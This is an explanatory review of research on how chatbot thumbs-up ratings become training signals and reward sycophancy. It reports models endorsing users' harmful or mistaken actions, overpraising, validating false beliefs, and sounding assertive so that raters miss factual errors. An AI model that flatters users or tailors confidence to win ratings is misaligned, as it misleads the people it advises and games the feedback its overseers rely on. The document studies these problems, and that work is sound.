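# How chatbot answers shape the thumbs-up ratings they receive

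## How a thumbs-up becomes a training signal

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI show buttons with each answer, usually a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, that let users rate it. Companies collect these user ratings to monitor a product's performance, to choose between versions of a model and, in some cases, to train the model. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why companies are interested in this data: it is free, satisfied users are good for business, and a model trained on users' ratings might adapt to each person's tastes.

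A chatbot addresses its answer to the person who will rate it. If the answer praises them, takes their side, sounds confident or promises that things will turn out well, it may get a thumbs-up that the advice alone would not have earned. How much this matters depends partly on how developers turn ratings into a training signal.

### From the click to the model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages in turning a raw language model into a chatbot. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal answers and then applies reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, one or more scoring procedures grade them, and the training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A reward signal is any score that training pushes the model to raise.

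Training requires scores faster than live users can supply them. One training run that Meta described in 2025 took on the order of 10,000 steps with 128 examples per step, or more than a million examples in a day or two. Companies therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer, and use its prediction as the score.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how Meta trained a model on the hearts that users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach to messages. The same method would work for a thumbs-up. The researchers assembled a million records, each containing up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the answer, and a label: 1 if the user had attached a heart, 0 if not. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so they raised the share of records with hearts to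 one in ten. They then gave a small language model a new output layer that returns a single number *p* between 0 and 1, and trained it with a penalty of −log *p* for every record with a heart and −log(1 − *p*) for every record without. The penalty is large when the model is confident and wrong, so *p* settles near the share of similar answers in the records that got a heart. The trained model, called a reward model, can then score answers that no user has seen.

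The label 0 can mean that the user disliked the answer, thought it was good but didn't rate it, or never finished reading it. So *p* estimates the chance that the user clicks thumbs-up, not how good they thought the answer was. A company can avoid this by leaving out unrated answers, but then it learns only from the few people who rate.

In the reinforcement learning stage, Meta's chatbot wrote four candidate answers to a prompt and the reward model scored them. The training software used the scores to select one answer and updated the chatbot towards it. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model limited the change.

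The click rarely acts alone. OpenAI weighs whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behavior, as well as whether users like them. In its simplest form the total reward is a weighted sum,

total reward = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ,

where each *r* is one reward signal and each *w* its weight. Meta used 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety and, in three versions of the model, 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts, with a separate set of prompts for each signal. A small weight does not guarantee a small effect, since much depends on how easily the model can raise each signal and on whether the others pull against it. OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs data in its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days because the model had become sycophantic, that is, too ready to tell users what they wanted to hear.

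Thumbs ratings can also train a chatbot directly, without a reward model. Learning from human preferences usually involves comparing two answers to the same prompt, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates only one. Williams and colleagues therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which updates the chatbot using single answers marked good or bad. They repeated the cycle several times with simulated users. After each update, conversations with the new version supplied the next batch of ratings, so the model's behavior shaped its next training data.

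Companies also use ratings outside training, in A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a model and compare how they behave. OpenAI runs such tests on a small number of users before a launch and looks at thumbs ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. The tests have to be large when ratings are rare. Meta ran at least a million prompts through each version. At one heart per thousand messages, a million prompts yield about a thousand hearts, and a difference of less than roughly 9% between two versions could easily be due to chance.

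Randomly assigning users to chatbot versions makes the groups alike, so a difference in ratings beyond chance comes from the versions. The test cannot show whether better advice or a more pleasing manner caused the difference. If developers use the result to decide which version to release, ratings select among models much as a reward signal selects among answers.

### Users, annotators and independent judges

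Users know what they needed, and they usually have a stake in the answer because it is about their own code, symptoms or marriage. Companies pay annotators to compare or score answers under written guidelines. Han and colleagues got their helpfulness and safety signals from annotators, but they reasonably object to relying on annotators alone, because the guidelines reflect what researchers think users want and miss some of real users' goals and circumstances. Annotators have little to gain from seeing a stranger's business plan praised, but a confident tone or a tidy layout can sway them too.

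An independent judgment comes from a person, test or record that the answer could not have influenced. Examples include a program that runs the chatbot's code and checks the output, and a solution that an expert wrote before seeing the chatbot's answer.

Users and annotators disagree fairly often. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) compares ratings from visitors to a public Meta chatbot with the views of crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. The crowdworkers agreed with 79% of the visitors' dislikes but only 70% of their likes. This does not prove the visitors wrong, since a crowdworker may not know what a visitor wanted. But the complaints were mostly that the chatbot had wandered off topic or said something nonsensical or incorrect, and a crowdworker can spot much of that. Agreement would probably be lower for subtle errors in advice that the user was glad to get.

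### What a rating depends on

A little notation makes the difference between a user rating and an independent judgment exact. Let *s* be the substance of an answer, meaning the claims and advice in it. Let *f* be its framing: everything else in the answer that can move a rating, such as praise, agreement, certainty, warmth, length and layout. Let *u* be the user's state at the moment of the click, including their beliefs, mood and hopes. Then

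user rating = *R*(*s*, *f*, *u*)

independent judgment = *Q*(*s*).

The model produces both *s* and *f*. It can also change *u*, because the user reads the answer before rating it. If *u*₀ is the state in which the user asked the question and *g* describes the effect of reading the reply, then *u* = *g*(*u*₀, *s*, *f*), and

user rating = *R*(*s*, *f*, *g*(*u*₀, *s*, *f*)).

Framing appears twice in this expression, because it is pleasant or unpleasant in itself and because it affects the reader. Training on ratings rewards anything that raises *R*, but only better substance raises *Q*. The two often rise together. OpenAI remarks that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a model that learns to avoid whatever went wrong improves on both measures. Training on ratings becomes a problem when the easiest way to raise *R* leaves *Q* unchanged or lowers it.

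*s* and *f* can't always be separated. An answer that agrees with a false belief has to contain something false, so its substance gets worse as its framing gets more agreeable. Warmth can also make an answer more useful, for instance if a frightened patient takes in more from a kind explanation than from a curt one. *Q*(*s*) is an ideal that real judges only partly meet.

An example from Williams and colleagues fits the notation well. Someone who has been trying to quit smoking asks a chatbot whether to smoke. Suppose he wrongly believes that smoking would help his mental health. A correcting answer strongly advises against it because smoking is very harmful. An agreeing answer tells him to go ahead whatever others may think, cites research on its mental health benefits, and adds that he can always quit once the stressful period is over.

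An independent judge would clearly prefer the correcting answer. But suppose, with invented numbers, that out of 100 people in this man's position, 50 would give the correcting answer a thumbs-up and 60 would give the agreeing answer one. A reward model that predicted clicks perfectly would score the answers 0.5 and 0.6, and reinforcement learning on that score would make the agreeing answer more common. The reward model would be correctly predicting what its makers trained it to predict, so improving a reward model's accuracy would not stop it from favoring the agreeing answer.

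Reading about the supposed research also makes the man surer of his belief than when he asked, and he rates the answer with that added confidence. The correcting answer might persuade him if it explains the mistake well, and people who have been talked out of a mistake are sometimes grateful. Which answer gets more thumbs-ups is therefore an empirical question, and the result may well depend on the topic, the person and the skill of the correction.

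### What the button leaves out

Most answers never get a rating. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) followed 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant for nine weeks. The developers left about 200 ratings in some 36,000 turns, roughly one for every two people, which the researchers attribute to a lack of motivation to interrupt their work. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) reports that users of Asta, an AI research assistant for scientists, rated so rarely that the researchers measured success by clicks on links instead. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), on a successor to BlenderBot 3, and *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), on rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude, provide further figures.

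| Service | How often users rate | Up and down | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3, larger version | 7% of turns | 4.0% of turns up, 3.0% down | *BlenderBot 3* |
| BlenderBot 3x | 4.8% of the bot's messages; 19% of conversations | 2.6% of messages up, 2.2% down | *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* |
| Google's coding assistant | 0.6% of turns; 2% of conversations | – | Nam and colleagues |
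| Meta AI | about 0.1% of messages | hearts only | Han and colleagues |
| Asta | under 2% of reports | – | *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* |
| Claude | – | 79.8% of 563,612 rated interactions up | Sharma and colleagues |

The two BlenderBots, from 2022 and 2023, have the highest feedback rates, but they were public research demonstrations, while the others are tools people use to get something done. People also give hearts less often than thumbs. These differences make the rates weak evidence that people have since become less willing to rate.

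The people who rate answers are also not a random sample. *Constraining Participation* (2024), which draws on a survey of ChatGPT users, found that technical background and frequency of use affect who gives feedback. The kind of task matters as well. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) drew one sample of about 100,000 conversations from all those with Microsoft's Copilot and another of the same size from those with at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They used the second sample only for the ratings, because they feared strong selection bias in which users give ratings and which tasks receive them. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a large OpenAI study, sorted messages by purpose. According to a passage quoted in Belshaw's *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?*, "Asking" messages, which seek information or advice, scored higher than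 the rest both with an automatic classifier and in users' direct feedback. A product's thumbs-up rate can therefore rise because people start asking it different things, even if its answers are no better.

Worse for anyone reading the totals, a user's opinion of an answer affects whether they rate it at all. Statisticians call such data missing not at random. Suppose a share *q* of users are satisfied, that satisfied users rate with probability *a* and that dissatisfied ones rate with probability *b*. The share of thumbs-up among the ratings is then

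*qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*),

which equals *q* only if *a* = *b* (leaving aside the cases where everyone is satisfied or nobody is). *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed system whose raw feedback implied a quality of 34%, against 83% after correction. For both figures to hold, dissatisfied users must have been between nine and ten times as likely to rate. The 83% is itself an estimate, but the BlenderBot 3x data point the same way on firmer ground. Crowdworkers there judged 82.5% of a sample of unrated messages to be good, although only 54% of the thumbs were up.

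Claude's 79.8% thumbs-up share does not fit the idea that users click mainly to complain, but it does not show how many users were satisfied. The share would be about the same if half were satisfied and rated four times as often as the others, or if 95% were satisfied and the dissatisfied rated nearly five times as often. The mix of rated conversations can also change over time. Sharma and colleagues point out that as models improve, complaints about plain failures may become rarer, leaving other kinds of conversation with a larger share of the ratings.

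A log of ratings covers only the answers that users received. If the would-be smoker got the agreeing answer and clicked thumbs-up, the company has no record of how he would have rated the correction. Sharma and colleagues note this limit in their own data. They also note that the ratings apply to whole conversations, so nobody can tell which reply earned the thumbs-up. A reward model has to estimate his reaction to the correction from the ratings of other people who did get corrected, and they may have differed from him in ways that matter. This problem doesn't arise when annotators or users compare two answers to the same prompt.

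A thumbs-up also enters the training data as a 1 with no reason attached, whether the answer was sound or a pleasing mistake. *Feedback by Design* (2026), summarizing earlier work, describes thumbs and short replies as noisy, sparse and skewed towards coarse verdicts of accept or reject. BlenderBot 3 showed a menu of reasons after a thumbs-down, but it combined "nonsensical" and "incorrect" in one entry, and a thumbs-up led to no menu. Nam and colleagues note that a user may be annoyed by a correct answer they do not understand, or pleased with a plausible one that is subtly wrong.

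Ratings still carry information about an answer's substance. Tomlinson and colleagues had a language model judge whether Copilot had completed each user's task. Across types of work activity, the model's judgments correlated strongly (above 0.75) with the share of positive thumbs. Both measures were low for image generation and data analysis and high for writing and explaining. But the model read the same conversations that the users had rated, so it could have missed the same errors they did. Agreement across whole categories of work is also weak evidence that ratings favor the better of two answers to the same question.

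## Agreement and flattery: rating an answer about yourself

To learn whether people prefer the more agreeable of two answers, researchers have to keep the question the same and change the answer. Early research on sycophancy mostly didn't use human raters. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the methods in use, such as asking a model "Are you sure?" to see whether it abandons a correct answer, and found none that measured how people perceive sycophantic answers. Several groups have since run experiments that measure this. Most of these concern the user's own conduct or opinions, so the answer is partly a judgment of the person who will rate it.

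A chatbot can please the person rating its answer by agreeing with them or by praising them. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate behaviors, since a model can lavishly compliment an argument and still reject it, or accept it without a compliment. Agreement usually changes the answer's verdict, while a chatbot can add praise to any verdict.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

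In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues began by comparing advice from chatbots with advice from people. They sent 11,587 prompts to 11 models, including four commercial systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and seven models with downloadable weights. Another language model, which the researchers had checked against human labels, picked out the replies that explicitly approved or disapproved of what the user had done or planned to do. The action endorsement rate is the share of these replies that approved.

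On 3,027 requests for personal advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was 48% higher. The article's chart labels each model with its difference from the human figure, so "48% higher" probably means 48 percentage points, which would put the models' average at about 87%.

A second set of 2,000 prompts came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The researchers used only posts where readers had voted against the poster, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The remaining 6,560 prompts described harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models endorsed 47% of these acts. The article's headline figure, that AI affirms users 49% more often than people do, matches the average of these three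 results.

The Reddit voters judged independently, since they never saw a chatbot's reply. But they heard only one side of each quarrel, and they share the norms of one online community. The human endorsement rate is also zero only because the study chose posts that had lost the vote. A fresh panel would have sided with some of those posters, so 51% somewhat overstates how far the models depart from human opinion. Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with crowdworkers' judgments and got a similar result.

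The Decoder, a news site, describes one of the cases. A poster asked whether it was all right to leave their trash hanging on a tree in a park that had no trash cans. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to a park without cans are expected to take their trash home. GPT-4o blamed the park instead of the poster and called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

Models newer than GPT-4o still overpraise. Vennemeyer and colleagues measured overpraise as the amount by which a model's praise exceeds what the situation warrants. Warranted praise depends on how good the user's contribution is and how well someone like that user would normally do, so a simple sum warrants congratulating a five-year-old but not an engineer. They found excessive praise in 15.1% of replies from GPT-5.4, 12.0% from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

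The rate of overpraise depended more on the subject than on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 0.3% of replies about chemistry and 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning. Judging praise excessive is partly a matter of taste, and two experienced schoolteachers agreed only moderately with the researchers' labels. Such disagreement could shift the percentages, but it could hardly explain so large a gap.

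### What endorsement does to a rating

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States, after registering their hypotheses and analyses. In the first, 804 people each read one of four quarrels adapted from the Reddit forum. Readers there had voted against the poster, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants, who did not know about the vote, imagined being the poster and read a reply that either endorsed the poster's behavior or agreed with the Reddit readers. They then wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel and answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

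The second experiment, with 801 people, repeated this but told some participants that the reply came from an AI system and others that it came from a person. In the third, 800 people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to endorse the user's actions or not to. The endorsing version took the user's side about as often as leading commercial chatbots do.

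| Effect of endorsement, in points | Imagined quarrel, style varied | Imagined quarrel, source varied | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
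| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

None of these effects is likely to be due to chance. In relative terms, endorsement raised quality ratings by 9 to 15% and the likelihood of returning by about 13%. It lowered willingness to apologize or make amends by 28%, 21% and 10% in the three experiments. Of the messages to the other person, 75% of those written after a critical reply contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% of those written after an endorsing one.

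The effect on quality ratings is moderate. The 0.46-point difference in the live chat is about a third of a standard deviation, judging by its confidence interval. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen rating of the endorsing chatbot would be higher than one of the critical chatbot about 59% of the time. Many people evidently rated the critical chatbot highly.

In the imagined quarrels, participants gave higher ratings to the verdict that the independent Reddit readers had rejected. The live chat shows that endorsement raises ratings when people's own behavior is at issue, but not how often the endorsing answer was the worse one. Nobody heard the other party to the quarrels discussed there, and some participants may well have been in the right. In a preprint of the same article, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they deliberately asked for ambiguous and fairly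 minor conflicts.

When a chatbot endorsed participants' conduct, their opinion of that conduct shifted about two to three times as much as their rating of the answer. The second way framing affects a rating is through the user's state of mind when they click. Someone who has just become surer they were right has a reason to think well of the reply that told them so. The experiments don't separate this effect from the pleasure of being supported. Participants often called the endorsing chatbot "objective," "fair" or "honest," which means many took its support as an impartial judgment.

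The first experiment also varied the style of the replies, which allowed it to separate the effect of endorsement from that of tone. Half of the replies were warm, informal and humanlike, and half were neutral and machinelike. Style did not significantly affect quality ratings, participants' likelihood of returning or their views of their own conduct, and it did not significantly change the effect of endorsement on any of these. Making the chatbot sound more detached would therefore probably not remove the advantage of endorsement.

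Moral trust, meaning trust in the adviser's integrity, was the exception. The humanlike style reduced the gain from endorsement by 0.57 points. If the 0.61 in the table is the effect with machinelike replies, as is usual in this kind of analysis, the gain almost disappeared when replies were humanlike. The confidence interval for the reduction nearly includes zero, so the reduction could be due to chance.

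Participants rated the same reply 0.64 points higher when they thought a person had written it, but endorsement had about the same effect whether the reply was labeled as human or machine. Telling users that they are talking to a machine may therefore lower all its ratings without reducing how much higher they rate replies that take their side.

The experiments had no neutral condition because the researchers found that people often read a neutral reply as mild approval. The effects in the table are differences between endorsement and disapproval, so they could reflect a bonus for endorsement, a penalty for disapproval, or both.

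### Whether it matters who wrote the prompt

Paid annotators also lean towards agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) analyzed annotators' choices between answers and found that they were more likely to prefer the one that matched the user's beliefs, after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) offer two explanations for why annotators favor answers that agree with the user. An annotator may choose the answer that seems kinder to the user, even without sharing the user's belief. Or the annotator may share the belief and choose the answer that seems right, which the paper calls self-agreement.

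Raters' preference for answers that agree with them should be strongest when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they nearly always hold the belief in question, while an outside annotator often doesn't. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on ratings from people who wrote the prompts produces more sycophantic reward models and chatbots than training on ratings from independent annotators. With thumbs-up data, the rater is always the person who wrote the prompt. If the conjecture is right, a company that replaces annotators' comparisons with its users' clicks gets fresher data but also a stronger preference for agreement.

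The experiments by Cheng and colleagues offer a partial test. Participants in the first two had not written the posts, while those in the third rated advice about their own quarrels. If the conjecture is right, the third experiment should show the largest effect on quality ratings, but it showed the smallest, at 0.46 points, compared with 0.64 and 0.90 in the first two. Chance could easily produce the gap between 0.64 and 0.46, but not the gap between 0.90 and 0.46.

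This is only weak evidence against the conjecture, because the experiments differed in other ways. In the imagined quarrels, a crowd had judged the poster to be in the wrong, while the real quarrels were ambiguous. People imagining a quarrel read a single reply, while people discussing their own had a conversation, which gave a critical chatbot more room to explain its criticism. The published percentages also imply that, after a critical reply, people rated how right they were at about 4.2 out of 7 in their own quarrels and about 3.3 to 3.6 in the imagined ones. People may side with themselves more readily, as self-agreement requires, and the critical chatbot may still have received good ratings because it handled their cases with more care.

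The participants in the first two experiments also weren't independent annotators, because the researchers had asked them to rate the reply as if they were the poster. Their ratings show that people who take the poster's side for just a few minutes will reward an answer for endorsing it, even if they didn't write the prompt or live through the quarrel. This fits Shapira and colleagues' first explanation, and it means that annotators whose guidelines tell them to imagine the user's point of view could bring the same bias into their comparisons.

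A proper test would use real prompts, each with an endorsing and a critical answer, and have three groups rate the same answers: the people who wrote the prompts, strangers who imagine having written them, and strangers who are simply asked which answer is better. Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of actually having written the prompt, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of imagining it.

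### Ratings of real conversations

The largest body of evidence from ordinary use comes from Sharma and colleagues' study of rated Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. They used Claude models to sort the conversations by their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The potential to distort beliefs is moderate if, for instance, Claude validates a questionable claim, and severe if it confirms a delusion. A conversation may distort value judgments if the user regularly asks Claude to rule on who is right or wrong, and it may distort actions if the user hands over significant personal decisions, often by asking for the exact words to send to a partner or relative.

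These categories are broader than sycophancy but overlap heavily with it. In a separate sample of ordinary Claude traffic, Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by validating what they already believed. It rarely invented things outright. Users typically sought confirmation, got it and built on it.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation. This held for distortion of beliefs, value judgments and actions. It also held across subject areas, so it isn't only because people rate conversations about relationships more generously than conversations about code.

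The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had already happened. Thumbs-up rates were well below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's advice against their own values, or to have adopted a value judgment that wasn't really theirs. But the rates were above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Sharma and colleagues infer that people can come to believe something false without noticing, and so have no reason to complain.

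That is plausible, but part of the contrast comes from how the researchers identified the two situations. A transcript rarely reveals that someone has acted against their values unless the person says so, and people who write that they regretted a message as soon as they sent it are unlikely to click thumbs-up. The signs of a newly adopted false belief include remarks such as "you've opened my eyes," which themselves express satisfaction. The low rates for regretted actions and the high rates for false beliefs would therefore both appear to some extent even if ratings were unrelated to the quality of the advice.

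The comparison with the average also compares different people who had different conversations. A user who wants Claude to confirm that a colleague is plotting against them may be an enthusiastic rater in general, or may click thumbs-up because Claude was patient over forty messages. Like other logs of ratings, this one also covers only the people who chose to rate and the answers they received. Sharma and colleagues draw a more limited conclusion that holds up better: the ratings don't show the pattern they should if users recognized and disliked this sort of answer.

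Such conversations are a small part of Claude's use. In the sample of ordinary traffic, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort beliefs. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for distortion of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. An error in the ratings that hardly affects a product's overall score could still matter a good deal for personal advice.

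### More agreement than usual

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues compared endorsing answers with disapproving ones. Two other research groups included a chatbot with no special instructions, so their experiments can test whether more agreement than usual raises ratings.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no instructions. Another was told to put accuracy first by pointing out flaws in the user's reasoning and holding its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good argument, while remaining respectful. The other two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. On factual questions where a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the version without instructions 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

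Two hundred people then each used one of the four versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. On five-point scales, the accuracy-first version averaged lower than the ordinary one for both satisfaction (3.76 versus 4.41) and trust (3.73 versus 4.26). Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one on any measure. The ordinary version was already quite agreeable, taking the user's stated view between 72% and 80% of the time on three standard tests.

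This suggests that in ratings of current chatbots, the penalty for disagreement matters more than any bonus for extra flattery. Naveed and Fain caution that their instructions changed the chatbot's manner along with its opinions, so participants may have objected to how it disagreed rather than to the disagreement itself. Cheng and colleagues found that style had little effect, which makes this less likely, but they varied warmth, not tact. The policy questions also had no correct answers, so nobody in the discussions rated a false answer above a true one.

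In a companion experiment, 198 people got feedback on e-mails they had drafted. Those who used the accuracy-first version added about 15 words to their drafts on average, compared with roughly 7 to 9 for those who used the other versions. But an automatic grader, blind to the version used, found no reliable difference in the quality of the finished e-mails. On an easy task, candid feedback may make users like a chatbot less without helping them much.

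Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that extra agreement can even lower a chatbot's ratings. Their 1,500 participants faced questions such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger or what the stock market would do. They first said which way they leaned. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, which was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Others talked to a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic, for which the figure was 59 points. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, though the evidence for that is weaker.

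Many of these decisions had real consequences for the participants, so they had a reason to want information. The ordinary chatbot gave them some. Although it favored their side, on average it moved their choices away from their initial leaning, and it made them more accurate on questions with a correct answer. A chatbot that withholds the counterarguments is less useful to someone making a decision. Conlon and Schwardmann suspect that existing models already provide close to the amount of validation that users like best.

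The result was different when people chose a chatbot to talk to. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. More than half (54.6%) picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. A thumbs-up could mean that the user felt understood or that they found the advice useful. Usefulness probably matters more in conversations about investments, while feeling understood may well matter more after a quarrel with a sister.

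### Praise that users notice

People sometimes recognize flattery as insincere. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. For half the participants, the chatbot presented both sides of the question until it knew the participant's opinion, then argued only for that opinion. For the other half, it kept presenting both sides. Within each half, the chatbot either praised the participant warmly or kept to a neutral, professional tone. Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a scale from 1 to 7.

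| | Adopts the user's opinion | Keeps presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praises the user | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with participants made the chatbot seem more authentic when it didn't also praise them, and less authentic when it did. Twenty-six participants who got both praise and agreement wrote skeptical comments, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man." Sun and Wang argue that people accept a single friendly signal at face value but wonder about the motive when they get several at once.

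The effect is small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in authenticity ratings, and the test only just reached statistical significance. Its link to trust is indirect. Sun and Wang estimate how the combination changes perceived authenticity and how authenticity correlates with trust. They also found effects in the opposite direction. Participants were less irritated by a chatbot that adopted their opinion and looked for fewer flaws in what it wrote. Praise gave them a stronger sense of human contact, which correlated with higher trust. The experiment doesn't establish that a flattering chatbot would get fewer thumbs-ups overall.

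It does agree with the one exception in the results of Cheng and colleagues, where a warm, humanlike style seemed to cancel most of the moral trust that an endorsing reply would otherwise have gained. Endorsing replies still received higher quality ratings in either style. People may doubt a flatterer's sincerity and still like the answer. If so, asking them about trust will reveal suspicion that thumbs-up ratings don't show.

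*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides perceived sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People who found a chatbot obsequious trusted it less (the correlations were −0.26 and −0.34), while those who found it excited trusted it more (0.24 and 0.25). How uncritically they thought it agreed with them had almost no relation to trust. The causation could run in either direction, since someone who already distrusts a chatbot may be quicker to call it obsequious.

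Users who discuss ChatGPT's sycophancy are divided as well. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), about 1.3% of the discussions mention a loss of trust, typically because the model praises everything, which makes its praise worthless as an evaluation. Other users defended its validation, and some used it as therapy. All of these people had noticed the behavior, so their comments are weak evidence about users who hadn't.

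Vennemeyer and colleagues cite research in which praise from computers affected people's mood, trust and evaluations even when they recognized it as insincere. Agreement in a neutral tone is much harder to notice. One of Sun and Wang's participants, a 26-year-old man, did notice that the chatbot was agreeing with him, but he did not think it was programmed to. He credited his own arguments: "I think I was making good points." The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to take his side whatever he said.

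## Confident tone, length and polish

A chatbot can also make an answer more appealing with features unrelated to the user. For example, an answer about a drug interaction or a broken program can sound certain, run to several paragraphs and have neat headings. These features matter most when readers can't check the substance, which is common because people often ask about things they don't know.

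Readers then have to judge competence by outward signs. These signs are fairly reliable when the writer is a person, because someone who writes a long, orderly answer has usually spent time on the subject, and someone who sounds certain risks embarrassment if they are wrong. A chatbot doesn't have to put in that time or risk embarrassment, and one sentence of instructions is enough to make it sound authoritative on any subject.

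Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a confident tone should persuade a reader:

odds that the answer is right, given the tone = odds before × P(confident | right) / P(confident | wrong)

Suppose a hypothetical doctor sounds certain 80% of the time when she is right and 20% of the time when she is wrong. If her answer had even odds of being right, hearing her sound certain raises those odds to four to one. If a chatbot sounds certain 90% of the time in both cases, its certainty doesn't change the odds that its answer is right. Readers who interpret the chatbot's confidence as they would the doctor's will overrate its answers.

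### Confidence and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave five language models hidden instructions about tone. One told the model to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another to answer with authority, as if it knew the topic well. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, with instructions to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. Because the tone instructions could also change how many errors the models made, the researchers checked a sample of answers themselves. The table excludes refusals.

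| Instruction | Answers with factual errors, by crowdworkers' count | By the researchers' count |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers flagged more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in assertive ones. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per instruction, so the rise in their own count could be due to chance. They also knew what they were testing. But the crowdworkers flagged fewer errors as the answers became more assertive, and nothing suggests that the answers were getting more accurate.

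A separate group rated overall quality from 1 to 5 and gave the cautious answers the lowest ratings. Quality ratings correlated strongly (0.68) with how assertive a third group found the answers, though this may be partly because good answers seem more assertive. In an earlier part of the study, refusals lowered quality ratings the most, and factual errors lowered them much less.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched public datasets of chosen and rejected answers to see whether expressing certainty helped an answer or expressing doubt hurt it. They looked for hedges, such as "I'm not sure," and strengtheners, such as "I'm certain." Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen answers and 5.02% of rejected ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% versus 2.72%). In direct comparisons, plain statements did better than either.

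These differences are small and may partly reflect quality, since models hedge more when they are wrong. A reward model trained on the same data provides cleaner evidence. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities followed only by the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's," so the correctness of an answer could not affect the scores. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

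Hedging lowers an answer's score, but emphatic certainty doesn't score higher than a plain statement. One reason may be that readers already take plain statements as confident. In a trivia game, 25 people saw the start of an assistant's reply and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when the opening was emphatic or plain, but only about 10% of the time when it was hedged. A chatbot that states its guesses plainly therefore gets most of the benefit of confidence without claiming to be certain.

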